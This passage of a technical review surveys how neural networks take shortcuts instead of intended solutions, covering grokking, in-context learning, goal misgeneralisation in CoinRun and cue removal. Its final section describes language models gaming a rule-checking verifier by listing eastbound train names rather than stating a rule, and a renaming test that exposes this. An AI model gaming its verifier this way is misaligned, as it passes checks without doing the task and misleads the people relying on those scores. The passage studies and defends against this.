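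A more surprising prediction is that a network can lose a general solution. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they answered perfectly, then continued training on only some of them. Below a certain number of sums, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The fall was sharp and came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They found the same pattern on other tasks. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks saw nothing new, so the size of the weights each solution needs is a better explanation than interference from other data.

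Near the critical size, both circuits might contribute to the output, giving middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking, and it is consistent with the theory but does not necessarily follow from it. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with clearly middling test accuracy, one of them at 83%. This is weaker evidence than the ungrokking result because many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data and then generalised fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that most of the six would have done the same with more training.

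The main objection to the theory is that grokking also happens without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights grew. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, though more weakly. If so, the theory could still hold, but a designer could not tell which solution training will favor from the sum of squared weights alone.

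*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that turning off weight decay after a network had grokked a task with nested brackets lowered accuracy by only 0.009. This shows that weight decay is not needed to keep a general solution in place, but not whether it helped produce one.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) finds that the time a network takes to grok is roughly proportional to λ^(−0.64), where λ is the strength of weight decay, so doubling weight decay shortens it by about a third. According to the paper, weight decay also helps determine where the boundary between memorising and generalising lies, which seems to contradict the prediction that the critical size stays fixed. Both may be true if training stops after a set time, because a network with weak weight decay can then run out of time before it generalises and look like one that never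 will.

### Memorising tasks instead of examples

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. To produce it, a designer trains a network on many tasks, hoping the network learns a method that works for any task of that kind. The network may instead memorise the training tasks and only identify which one the examples come from.

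Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this choice with urns of coloured balls, among other tasks. Each urn has its own mix of colours. The network receives a sequence of balls drawn with replacement from one urn and predicts the colour of the next. The task diversity, D, is the number of urns in the training data.

The memorising predictor knows these D urns. It calculates how likely each is to have produced the draws so far, and averages their mixes with those probabilities as weights. The generalising predictor knows only that any mix is equally likely, and it estimates the probability of a colour as

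(times the colour has come up + 1) / (number of draws + number of colours)

Suppose one training urn has 80% red balls and another has 30%, with the rest blue. After red, red, blue, the probability that the balls came from the first urn is 67%, so the memorising predictor's probability of red on the next draw is 0.67 × 80% + 0.33 × 30%, or about 64%. The generalising predictor's is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%. If 100 draws from a new urn with 5% red balls produce 5 reds, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of 6/102, or about 6%. The memorising predictor gives 30%, because it assigns almost all its probability to the second training urn.

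A test with new draws from the old urns would not reveal this failure. The memorising predictor does better on such a test because it needs fewer draws to recognise an urn than the generalising predictor needs to estimate a mix. For this reason, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, object to the word "memorising" and call the solution specialised, because the network has stored the urns rather than the sequences it trained on. A designer who wants a method that works for any urn can tell the two predictors apart only by using new urns.

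### A formula for loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues model a trained network's prediction as a weighted average of the two predictors, whose weights change during training. They treat training as if it weighed evidence for two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one hypothesis against another after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the first explains the data.

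For the odds before any data, they assume that training favours simple solutions. A predictor with description length K starts with a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where β sets how heavily complexity counts. The memorising predictor has to describe every training task, so its K grows with D. For the evidence, they compare the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks. A network learns less from each step as training goes on, so they count N steps as only γN^(1−α) steps' worth of evidence. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is then

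η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − C

where ΔL is the generalising predictor's loss minus the memorising predictor's, and C = ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) is the penalty for the extra complexity of memorising. The memorising predictor gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) in the average, and the generalising predictor gets the rest.

Here is the formula with invented numbers, taking α = 0.5 and γ = 1. With more tasks, C is larger because the list is longer, and ΔL is smaller because a longer list covers the possible tasks better, so knowing it gives less of an advantage.

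| | 10 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss advantage of memorising, ΔL | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Complexity penalty, C | 10 | 200 |
| Weight on memorising after 100 steps | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| Weight on memorising after 900 steps | 99.3% | almost 0 |
| Steps until the weights are equal | 400 | 1,000,000 |

At first the complexity penalty dominates, and the network generalises. But the penalty is fixed while the evidence for memorising keeps growing, so the network eventually memorises. In this example, generalisation lasts 2,500 times as long with a hundred times as many tasks. A designer who stopped training both networks after 900 steps would see the one with 10 tasks memorise and the one with 1,000 generalise. They might conclude that there is a threshold somewhere between those numbers, but according to the formula, that threshold depends on when training stops.

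The researchers tested the formula on transformers in three settings: the urns, linear regression and classification. In linear regression, each task is a hidden set of coefficients, and the network sees inputs with noisy outputs and predicts the next output. In classification, the network sees a series of labelled items and then a noisy copy of one of them, which it has to label. It can copy the label from the series or recall it from training.

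They fitted only α, β and γ, using some combinations of training time and task diversity, and then predicted the networks' outputs for all of them. They repeated this with different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the outputs for regression, agreed with 92% of the outputs for classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the outputs for urns. It also tracked which of the two predictors each network resembled more, with correlations of 0.98 or higher.

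That is a very good fit for a formula with only three parameters, but a designer would have to train networks to find them. The description lengths are also estimates, which Wurgaft and colleagues got by compressing the code and data for each predictor. The formula assumes that the network has only two predictors to choose from, and they tested it on sequences from the training tasks, not on new ones. The switch to memorising came later than predicted at the highest task diversities for which they measured it. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training brought the networks closer to the formula's predictions, but they think this effect wears off as training goes on.

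Cagnetta and Christensen explain the same order of events without fitting any parameters. They calculated how much data each predictor needs in the urn setting, which they describe as documents on different topics, each with its own word frequencies. A network can approximate the generalising predictor by learning one simple map from word counts to probabilities, and the data this takes does not depend on the number of topics. To store the topics, the network needs more words of training text than the number of topics multiplied by the vocabulary size. With 512 topics, a 32-word vocabulary and 128-word documents, that threshold is 512 × 32/128 = 128 documents. Doubling the number of topics raises it to 256 documents but does not change how much data the general solution needs. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely.

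In grokking, the order is reversed, and the network memorises first and generalises later. The two cases differ because a network that has learned the rule for addition cannot improve its answers by memorising sums, whereas a network that has learned the general method for urns can still lower its training loss by learning which urns are in the training data. With enough data and capacity, training will make it do so, because the intended solution is not the best solution to the task the designer set.

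### A race between circuits

In the cases so far, the network ends up with the cheapest solution, and learning speed affects only how soon. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, argue that speed can also determine which solution the network learns. In their task, each item in a fixed collection has one of two labels. The network sees 100 labelled items, followed by one of them without its label. It can find the matching item and copy its label, or recall the label from training. Only copying works for new items. The networks memorised the labels when the collection had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and copied when it had far more.

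Nguyen and Reddy trained the network's memorising part separately and found that it could memorise 50,000 items given enough time, which suggests that the larger collections did fit in the network. They propose that the network adds the logits of two largely independent circuits, one that copies and one that memorises. Each circuit learns only from the errors that the other leaves. When the memorising circuit has lowered the probability of the wrong label from about 50% to 1%, the copying circuit learns at a fiftieth of its original speed. As a result, the network never learns to copy if memorising finishes first.

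Nguyen and Reddy found that memorising time grows as the number of items to the power 0.7, and calculated that the time to learn copying grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The threshold number of items, at which the two times are equal, should therefore grow as the sequence length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. In full transformers, they measured a power of 1.41. So doubling the length of the sequence multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.7, even though the memorising circuit and its capacity stay the same.

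Whether a network learns copying also depends partly on a weak clue that helps the copying circuit get started. In a random series of labelled items, one label is usually slightly more common than the other, and the final item is slightly more likely to have it. When Nguyen and Reddy removed this clue by giving every series exactly 50 items with each label, the threshold rose sharply and many more networks failed to learn copying. A careful designer might well balance the labels to remove a possible shortcut, but in this task that would make the intended solution harder to learn.

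*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. It measured how long transformers of different sizes took to generalise on modular division and to memorise the same amount of random data. Memorising time depended almost entirely on how much of the network's capacity the data filled. The fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half. Small networks took longer to memorise than to generalise, and they generalised without delay even when they had room to memorise everything. Grokking began roughly at the size where the two times were equal, although this estimate was consistently somewhat off.

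### Where the explanations disagree

Slowing the learning of one solution can show whether speed or simplicity decides which solution a network ends up with, because it should change the outcome only if speed matters. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested this with sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, according to one of a fixed number of sets of probabilities. With fewer than about 94 sets, the networks memorised them without ever learning the general method. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing what the network could compute, this threshold roughly doubled. When they instead labelled each sequence with the set that generated it, which speeds up memorising, the threshold rose tenfold. The second result is harder to interpret because the labels also make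 memorising simpler, but the first is good evidence that speed sets this threshold.

They also found signs of a second threshold, at about 7,000 sets. Between the two thresholds, the networks learned the general method first and later switched to memorising. The switch came later as the number of sets approached 7,000. Above that number, the networks should never switch, because they cannot store and retrieve so many sets. The figure is extrapolated from the growing delays, and another extrapolation method gives about 5,000. In this task, whether a network learns the general method at all depends on how quickly it learns that method, and whether it keeps using it depends on how much it can store.

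In ungrokking, a network that has already learned the general solution loses it when the designer removes examples. A race between solutions doesn't by itself explain this loss, because the race is already over, but a change in their relative efficiency does. Nguyen and Reddy's own model needs a similar assumption to explain transient generalisation. In their task, copying already gives the right answer, so memorising adds little, and copying fades only if weight decay acts more strongly on the copying circuit than on the memorising one.

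The explanations also differ about what happens near a threshold. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives every network with the same settings the same mixture of the two predictors. If two circuits race, small differences in the starting weights decide which one wins, so each network should end up with one or the other. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks close to their threshold, and nearly all either learned to copy early or never did, so an average over the runs would not describe any of them.

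Variety can matter even without a race, though. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the equations of training exactly for a very simple attention model that learns linear regression. With weight decay, the loss in this model has only one minimum, so training ends in the same place wherever it starts. With 10 training tasks, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100, the error on new tasks fell steadily. The model changed from memorising to generalising without any competition between circuits. However, each training example is a separate task, so we can't tell from this model whether the number of examples or the number of tasks made the difference.

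### Using such thresholds outside toy tasks

The thresholds don't transfer to other tasks. In these experiments, they range from 94 sets of probabilities to about 10,000 labelled items, and they depend on the length of the sequences, the starting weights, the training time and the size of the network. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks need more tasks before they generalise, which fits Song and Ye's finding that larger networks memorise faster. A designer therefore cannot assume that a larger network will generalise from the same number of tasks as a small one.

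It is also unclear whether a realistic task has a single threshold. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation depends on two separate groups of circuits, one efficient but slow to learn and the other inefficient but quick to learn. A language model needs spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these probably differ widely in both speed of learning and efficiency. The model could then generalize in some abilities while still relying on memorization in others, and its average test score would rise smoothly.

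More data may not always help. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on parity in which networks generalised from smaller datasets but failed to learn from a larger one in the time available.

Based on this work, a designer can train the actual network on several amounts of data, with several random seeds for each, and look for a jump in test accuracy. If there are several tasks, the test has to use whole tasks that the network has never seen, and the designer should repeat it during training, because a network that passes early may fail later. The designer can also time how long the network takes to memorise random answers, as Song and Ye did. If that takes much longer than doing well on the test, the network is unlikely to memorise the training answers before it learns the general solution. Because of ungrokking, the designer should also repeat the tests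 after any further training on a smaller dataset.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, in a simplified attention model, the number of training tasks needed does not depend on which tasks the test contains. If this holds more widely, designers need to find that number only once for a given training set-up, not again for each new use.

All of these measurements concern memorising. A shortcut such as judging stars and moons by their position works on every example from the same source, so it costs no more with a million pictures than with a thousand. If the shortcut fails on a small share of the examples, the network can keep it and memorise the exceptions. The efficiency argument extends naturally to this case, although none of these experiments included such a shortcut. In the earlier invented example, each memorised example costs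 0.1 and the general solution costs 150. If the shortcut costs 50, the general solution becomes cheaper once memorising the exceptions costs more than 100, which takes just over 1,000 exceptions. The designer then needs about 10 million examples if one in 10,000 is an exception, or about 100,000 if one in 100 is. If there are no exceptions, adding data never makes the general solution cheaper than the shortcut.

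## Changing the training data so that shortcuts fail

A designer who knows of a shortcut can remove the cue it relies on from the training data, or add distinguishing inputs, on which the shortcut gives wrong answers. For instance, to stop a network from diagnosing pneumonia by recognising the hospital, a designer could cover the metal tokens on the scans or add scans of healthy patients from the hospitals where pneumonia is most common.

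### Removing a cue by hand

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, wanted a network to learn about objects from unlabelled photographs. They cut two square patches from the same photograph, the second in one of the eight positions around the first, and trained the network to identify that position. Random guessing is right one time in eight. A person who recognises a cat's ear in one patch and its nose in the other can do much better, and Doersch and colleagues argued that a network would also have to recognise objects and their parts to do well.

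The researchers designed the task to rule out several easier solutions. They took both patches from one photograph because a network could spot a patch from a different photograph by its colours and lighting. Lines and textures continue across patches that touch, so the researchers left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide. They also shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels in each direction, because long lines can still cross such a gap.

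For some photographs, the network still found an easier solution. Some camera lenses shrink one colour, usually green, slightly towards the centre of the picture, which leaves thin green and magenta fringes (chromatic aberration). The fringes vary across the picture, so a network that detects them can locate each patch in the photograph and use those locations to get the patches' relative position. Doersch and colleagues noticed this when they looked up which patches the network treated as similar. Some of the matches showed quite different things but came from the same place in their photographs.

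To confirm it, they trained another network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, the average error was 0.255, whereas always guessing the centre gives 0.371. They then removed the fringes by taking out the part of each pixel's colour that lies along the line from magenta to green. With a = (−1, 2, −1) as that direction in red, green and blue, they multiplied each pixel by the matrix

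B = I − aᵀa / (aaᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. A pure green pixel (0, 1, 0) becomes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and a magenta one (1, 0, 1) becomes (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). Both are grey, so the fringes lose their colour, while red and blue stay distinct. Another fix, which worked about as well, was to keep one colour channel of each patch and replace the other two with noise.

After the colour projection, the error on the best 10% of photographs rose to 0.321. It may have stayed below 0.371 because traces of the fringes remained, or because the network could guess a patch's position from its content, since sky is usually at the top. The network learned something useful about objects with either fix. When Doersch and colleagues trained it further to detect objects in photographs, it scored 45.7 with one fix and 46.3 with the other on a 100-point scale, while a network that started from random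 weights scored 39.8.

### Training a second network to remove cues

Finding the colour fringes took some luck. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, gave the job to a second network, which they called a lens. They assumed that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest for an opponent to take away. The lens receives an image x and returns a slightly altered image L(x). The main network trains on the altered images to lower its loss on the task, and the lens trains to lower

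−(main network's loss on L(x)) + λ · ‖x − L(x)‖²

The first term falls when the task gets harder for the main network. The second grows with every change to the pixels, and λ sets its weight. Because the second term penalizes blanking out the whole picture, the lens does best by making small changes that destroy a lot of information about the answer.

Minderer and colleagues tested the lens on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The network had to tell whether a photograph had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and they added an arrow in the corner that showed the answer. They then measured how well a simple classifier could recognise the objects from the features the network had learned. Its accuracy was 17.8% without the lens and 76.8% with it, compared with 81.8% for photographs that had never had an arrow. When they added colour fringes instead, the lens raised accuracy from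 19.3% to 73.5%. In both cases, the lens recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

In ordinary photographs, the lens hid watermarks and logos, whose lettering shows which way is up. Subtracting the altered image from the original shows what the lens removed, so a designer can also use the lens, like the audits described earlier, to find cues.

The lens removes whatever makes the task easy, though, which can include useful features. A dog's eyes, for example, help to show which way up the picture is, but a network meant to recognise dogs should probably learn about them. Minderer and colleagues therefore trained the main network on both altered and original images and combined the features from both. This suits someone who wants features for many later tasks, but it is less suitable for a designer who needs the network to stop using a cue, because the original images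 still contain it. Because the lens is penalised for changing pixels, it may also leave in shortcuts that fill much of the picture, such as the water behind a bird.

### Robots that follow the scene and ignore the instruction

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. People often record the demonstrations for each task with a slightly different camera angle or background. The model can then identify the task from the scene without using the instruction.

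Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, a study from October 2026, tested for this by crossing instructions and scenes:

| | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | seen in training | crossed test |
| Instruction B | crossed test | seen in training |

In a crossed test, the robot succeeds if it does the task in the instruction, and takes the shortcut if it attempts the task paired with that scene in training. It can also do neither. One existing model, π0, succeeded in 70% of simulated trials with the pairings it had trained on. With crossed pairings, it never succeeded and attempted the scene's task in 99% of trials.

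Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the model's visual features alone. Training improves the classifier but pushes the visual features in the opposite direction, so that the classifier fails. The instruction does not go through the classifier, so it remains a reliable guide to the task. These are the results on crossed pairings:

| Setting and model | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after | Success before | Success after |
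|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Simulation, π0.5 | 100% | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| Simulation, SmolVLA | 0% | 0% | 10% | 73% |
| Real robot, SmolVLA | 27.5% | 0% | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| Real robot, SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the simulated tasks, the cue was the camera angle. On the real robot, which had to put a cup on the left or right, the cue was the cup's colour together with a blue towel in the background. SmolVLA-V1, a variant of SmolVLA built on an older vision-language model, took the shortcut far more often than SmolVLA on the real robot, although both were trained on the same demonstrations. In simulation, SmolVLA never took the shortcut but still failed 90% of crossed trials at first, so a designer has to measure success as well as shortcuts. The average for π0.5 combines two training runs in which scrubbing worked with a third in which the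 model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Its success on the familiar pairings also fell from 66% to 45%.

After training, Gerigk and colleagues could still read the task from the visual features with a probe, so scrubbing had not deleted the cue. They think the features kept shifting during training, which made them harder to learn from than the instruction.

To use this method, a designer needs to know which task each demonstration shows, but not what the cue is. The right strength of scrubbing depends on the model and the setting. Gerigk and colleagues chose it by trying values and seeing which reduced shortcuts and improved success on crossed pairings, so they tuned the method on the kind of test they report. Choosing the strength this way requires some distinguishing inputs, and they acknowledge that there is no known reliable way to choose it without them. The method also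 assumes that the scene should not determine the task. This was true in their experiments, which had two tasks each, but a household robot may often have to infer what to do from what it sees.

### Adding levels where the shortcut fails

Some cues can't be removed because they are part of the task. In CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. The network that controls the character, called the agent, can get the coin by learning either "go to the coin" or "go right". The designer can't remove the right-hand side of the level, but can put the coin somewhere else.

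In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in new conditions keeps its skills but uses them for an unintended goal. "Goal" here means a description that predicts the agent's behaviour, and implies nothing about what is inside the network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the agent could achieve the intended goal in the new conditions after a little extra training, because an agent that couldn't may simply lack the skill.

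When a shortcut fails, an agent that keeps its skills can do more harm than one that loses them. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

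The same thing can happen in a language model without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown quantities, in which the computer asks the user for both values and then answers. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" All ten examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask something before you answer", whereas an example with no unknowns would have fitted only the first.

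In CoinRun, the distinguishing inputs are levels with a moved coin. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the agents ran past the coin less often as the share rose. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presents the same experiment, and a reader, adamShimi, commented that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third. The commenter also noted that agents died or got stuck more often as moved coins became more common, so the overall score improved by less than the drop in this failure suggests.

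Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level during training. Agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. In the recordings on the web page *coinrun videos*, an agent that has only seen coins at the end runs to the end, misses the coin and stays there until time runs out. With the 20% range, the coins stayed close to their usual place, but Shah and colleagues picked the position in steps of 10%, so about two thirds of the training levels had a coin that was not quite at the end.

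### How little a rare exception costs

Suppose that a coin is worth 1 and that an agent with the intended goal always gets it. If the coin is moved in 2% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end still scores at least 0.98 on average. If it runs into half of the moved coins by chance, it scores 0.99. Learning the intended goal would therefore raise its average score by at most 0.02, and this small gain is hard to separate from the effects of everything else the agent could still improve, such as jumping at the right moment.

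*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this arithmetic into a theorem. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, let scores run from 0 to 1, and suppose that training ends with an agent whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, that agent may pursue the wrong goal perfectly. It matches the best agent on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If a share β of the levels it meets after deployment are distinguishing, and it loses more than C on each, its average loss there is more than βC. With α = 0.02 and ε = 0.03, training could end with this agent. With β = 1 and C = 0.5, it would lose more than half of the available score after deployment.

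The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. In CoinRun, including 2% of levels where the shortcut failed prevented most of the failures. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three simple grid worlds, ordinary training needed about 1% of such levels in one and about 10% in the other two. As with the thresholds for memorising, a designer has to measure the share needed for each task.

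Whether training corrects a wrong goal depends on how much reward the agent loses by pursuing it, and that loss can be small even if every level contains some evidence against the goal. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by collecting apples and can also pick up shields, which protect it from monsters but earn nothing. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Preferring shields had lost them very little reward during training. Agents trained on 100-step games played many steps without monsters and learned to go for the apples.

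The timing of the exceptions may also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, most of them with one target object first and a different one later. The agents' preferences for the colour or shape of the first target persisted after the second stage of training. If both targets shared a feature, such as colour, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the agents learned to value the second target's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. By analogy, an agent that already runs to the right may learn little about coins from later levels where running right still usually works. The evidence is indirect, because Brown and Young were teaching new goals rather than correcting an old one, but it is a reason to mix in distinguishing inputs from the start.

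### Collecting the coin by accident

Moving the coin also makes a good test, but the score is easy to misread because an agent can often run into the coin without seeking it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* in the usual way, and it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple baseline that moves right at every step, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50% of levels.

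The remaining 3.63 percentage points could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. To check, Armstrong and colleagues watched it play, and in one level saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Shah and colleagues controlled for skill more cleanly by comparing the agent with itself. They made the coin invisible and found that the agent's score hardly changed.

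Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct the agent without rewarding it on the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, recorded play from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two reward functions that fitted the original levels but disagreed on the new ones. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person could choose between them by comparing a high-scoring image for each. The person needed to make only one choice because ACE had found the inputs on which the choice mattered. An agent trained on the chosen function collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, 16.2 points above the baseline. Without the person's choice, an agent that maximised the average of the two functions reached 65.42%. Part of the gain may have come from training on levels with moved coins, which the baseline agent had not done.

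### Training against the worst levels

If distinguishing levels exist but are very rare, a designer can have training look for them and use them more often. Minimax-regret training does this by measuring regret, the difference between an agent's score on a level and the best score that any agent could get there:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V(π, θ) is the average score of agent π on level θ, and the maximum is over all possible agents π′. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the mix that gives the agent the most regret, and the agent trains on those levels to reduce its regret.

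A mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner has zero regret on those levels and, say, a regret of 0.9 on the rest. In ordinary training, its average regret is 0.009. An adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the average would be 0.9 until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

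The adversary searches for levels with high regret rather than low scores, because a low score can just mean that a level is impossible. If walls surround the cheese, every mouse scores zero, so an adversary searching for low scores could keep choosing that level and the mouse would learn nothing. The regret on an impossible level is zero, because no mouse could do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best result on this objective has a regret of at most ε on any mix of the available levels, however common the distinguishing ones are. If the agent can see the whole level, this holds because there is an agent that plays every level as well as possible, and it has no regret on any mix. An agent within ε of that result has a regret of at most ε on the worst mix, and so on every other mix. If the agent sees only part of the level, the guarantee has to allow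 for the regret that no agent could avoid.

Real adversaries search only some of the levels. The simplest one that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested draws levels from the original mix, estimates the agent's regret on each one, and keeps the ones with the highest regret for further training. A stronger one, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of the mix, but all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. When given exact regret values, ACCEL did well in all three grid worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

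If there are no distinguishing levels, the simple adversary has none to keep. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese. Its edits could not do this in the main experiments. A designer who lets the edits move the cheese has already supplied much of the answer, even if they don't realise that the corner is a shortcut.

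The methods can also fail because they estimate regret badly. Outside a toy problem, nobody knows the best possible score on a level, so the adversary uses the best score that the agent has ever achieved there. This estimate caused problems in a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests and only the chests earn reward. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, which makes "collect every key" a good goal. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. If a mouse busy collecting keys has never opened more than one chest on such a level and opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, even though it could have opened three. The adversary then discards a level that the mouse needs for training. In this game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

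Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on the rare levels. If it is wrong there, this kind of training amplifies the error as well.

### Choosing between the two procedures

Removing a cue works best when the cue is unrelated to the concept and the designer can separate it from the rest of the input, as with colour fringes. Removal requires no new examples or answers, so it may be the only choice for a fixed collection of old photographs or scans. But the designer has to check what the network uses once the cue is gone, because the network may rely on the next easiest cue, as the networks of Scimeca and colleagues did without colour.

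Adding distinguishing inputs is better when the cue is part of the task, like the right-hand side of a CoinRun level, or when it is sometimes useful evidence. It can also work against shortcuts the designer hasn't thought of, if they give wrong answers on the same inputs. For example, moving the coin penalises an agent both for running to the wall and for simply moving right. Koch and colleagues found that these are different goals when they let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall.

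Someone has to produce these inputs and know the right answers to them, which is easy with a game or a simulator. Scans of healthy patients from a hospital that mostly treats pneumonia may be hard to get, and in that case covering the tokens is at least a first step. A designer who can get only a few distinguishing inputs may do better to keep them for testing, or for choosing settings as Gerigk and colleagues did. If they were added to a large training set, they would barely raise the loss of a network that uses the shortcut.

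### Shortcuts that nobody has looked for

Neither procedure affects a shortcut that no person or search has found, except by luck. In the patch task, the gap and the random shifts had no effect on colour fringes. An automatic lens finds only cues that it can hide with small changes to the picture, and an adversary can choose only levels that its generator or its edits can produce. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training an agent in an environment that fits more than one goal may cause goal misgeneralisation, so more training in the same environment gives no assurance that the agent has learned the intended goal.

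Shah and colleagues think the hardest part of adding variety is anticipating which kinds will matter, because many conditions stay the same throughout training and nobody thinks to vary them. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's meetings with her friends before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met them in restaurants, so every example fitted both "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice would like". A designer in 2019 could have added video calls to the training data, but would have needed a reason to think of them.

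## Writing a verifier that rewards only the intended kind of answer

In reinforcement learning, the verifier's scores determine which answers training reinforces. If the verifier accepts answers that don't use the intended concept, and these are easier to find than the intended ones, the designer has created a shortcut even if the training data are sound.

For language models, the verifier is often a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Training a model with rewards from such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program applies its criterion exactly, but the criterion can accept answers the designer didn't intend to reward.

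### A list of names in place of a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, for example their colours, and states whether each train goes east or west. The model has to find a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

A model can write the same rule in many ways, so the verifier applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with a stored answer. An answer passes if it implies "goes east" for every eastbound train and for no westbound train. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, train1 has a blue car and goes west, and there are no other trains. The rule "a train with a red car goes east" passes, but so does the statement "train0 goes east". A list of the eastbound trains passes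 this check on any puzzle, and a model can write it without looking at the cars.

To expose such lists, Helff and colleagues check the same answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names but the same properties:

| | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound train | train0, with a red car | t1, with a red car |
| Westbound train | train1, with a blue car | t2, with a blue car |
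| "A train with a red car goes east" | passes | passes |
| "train0 goes east" | passes | fails |

The list fails because it implies nothing about t1. This method is called isomorphic perturbation testing because the two puzzles have the same logical structure. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the copy. The method needs only the model's answer, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

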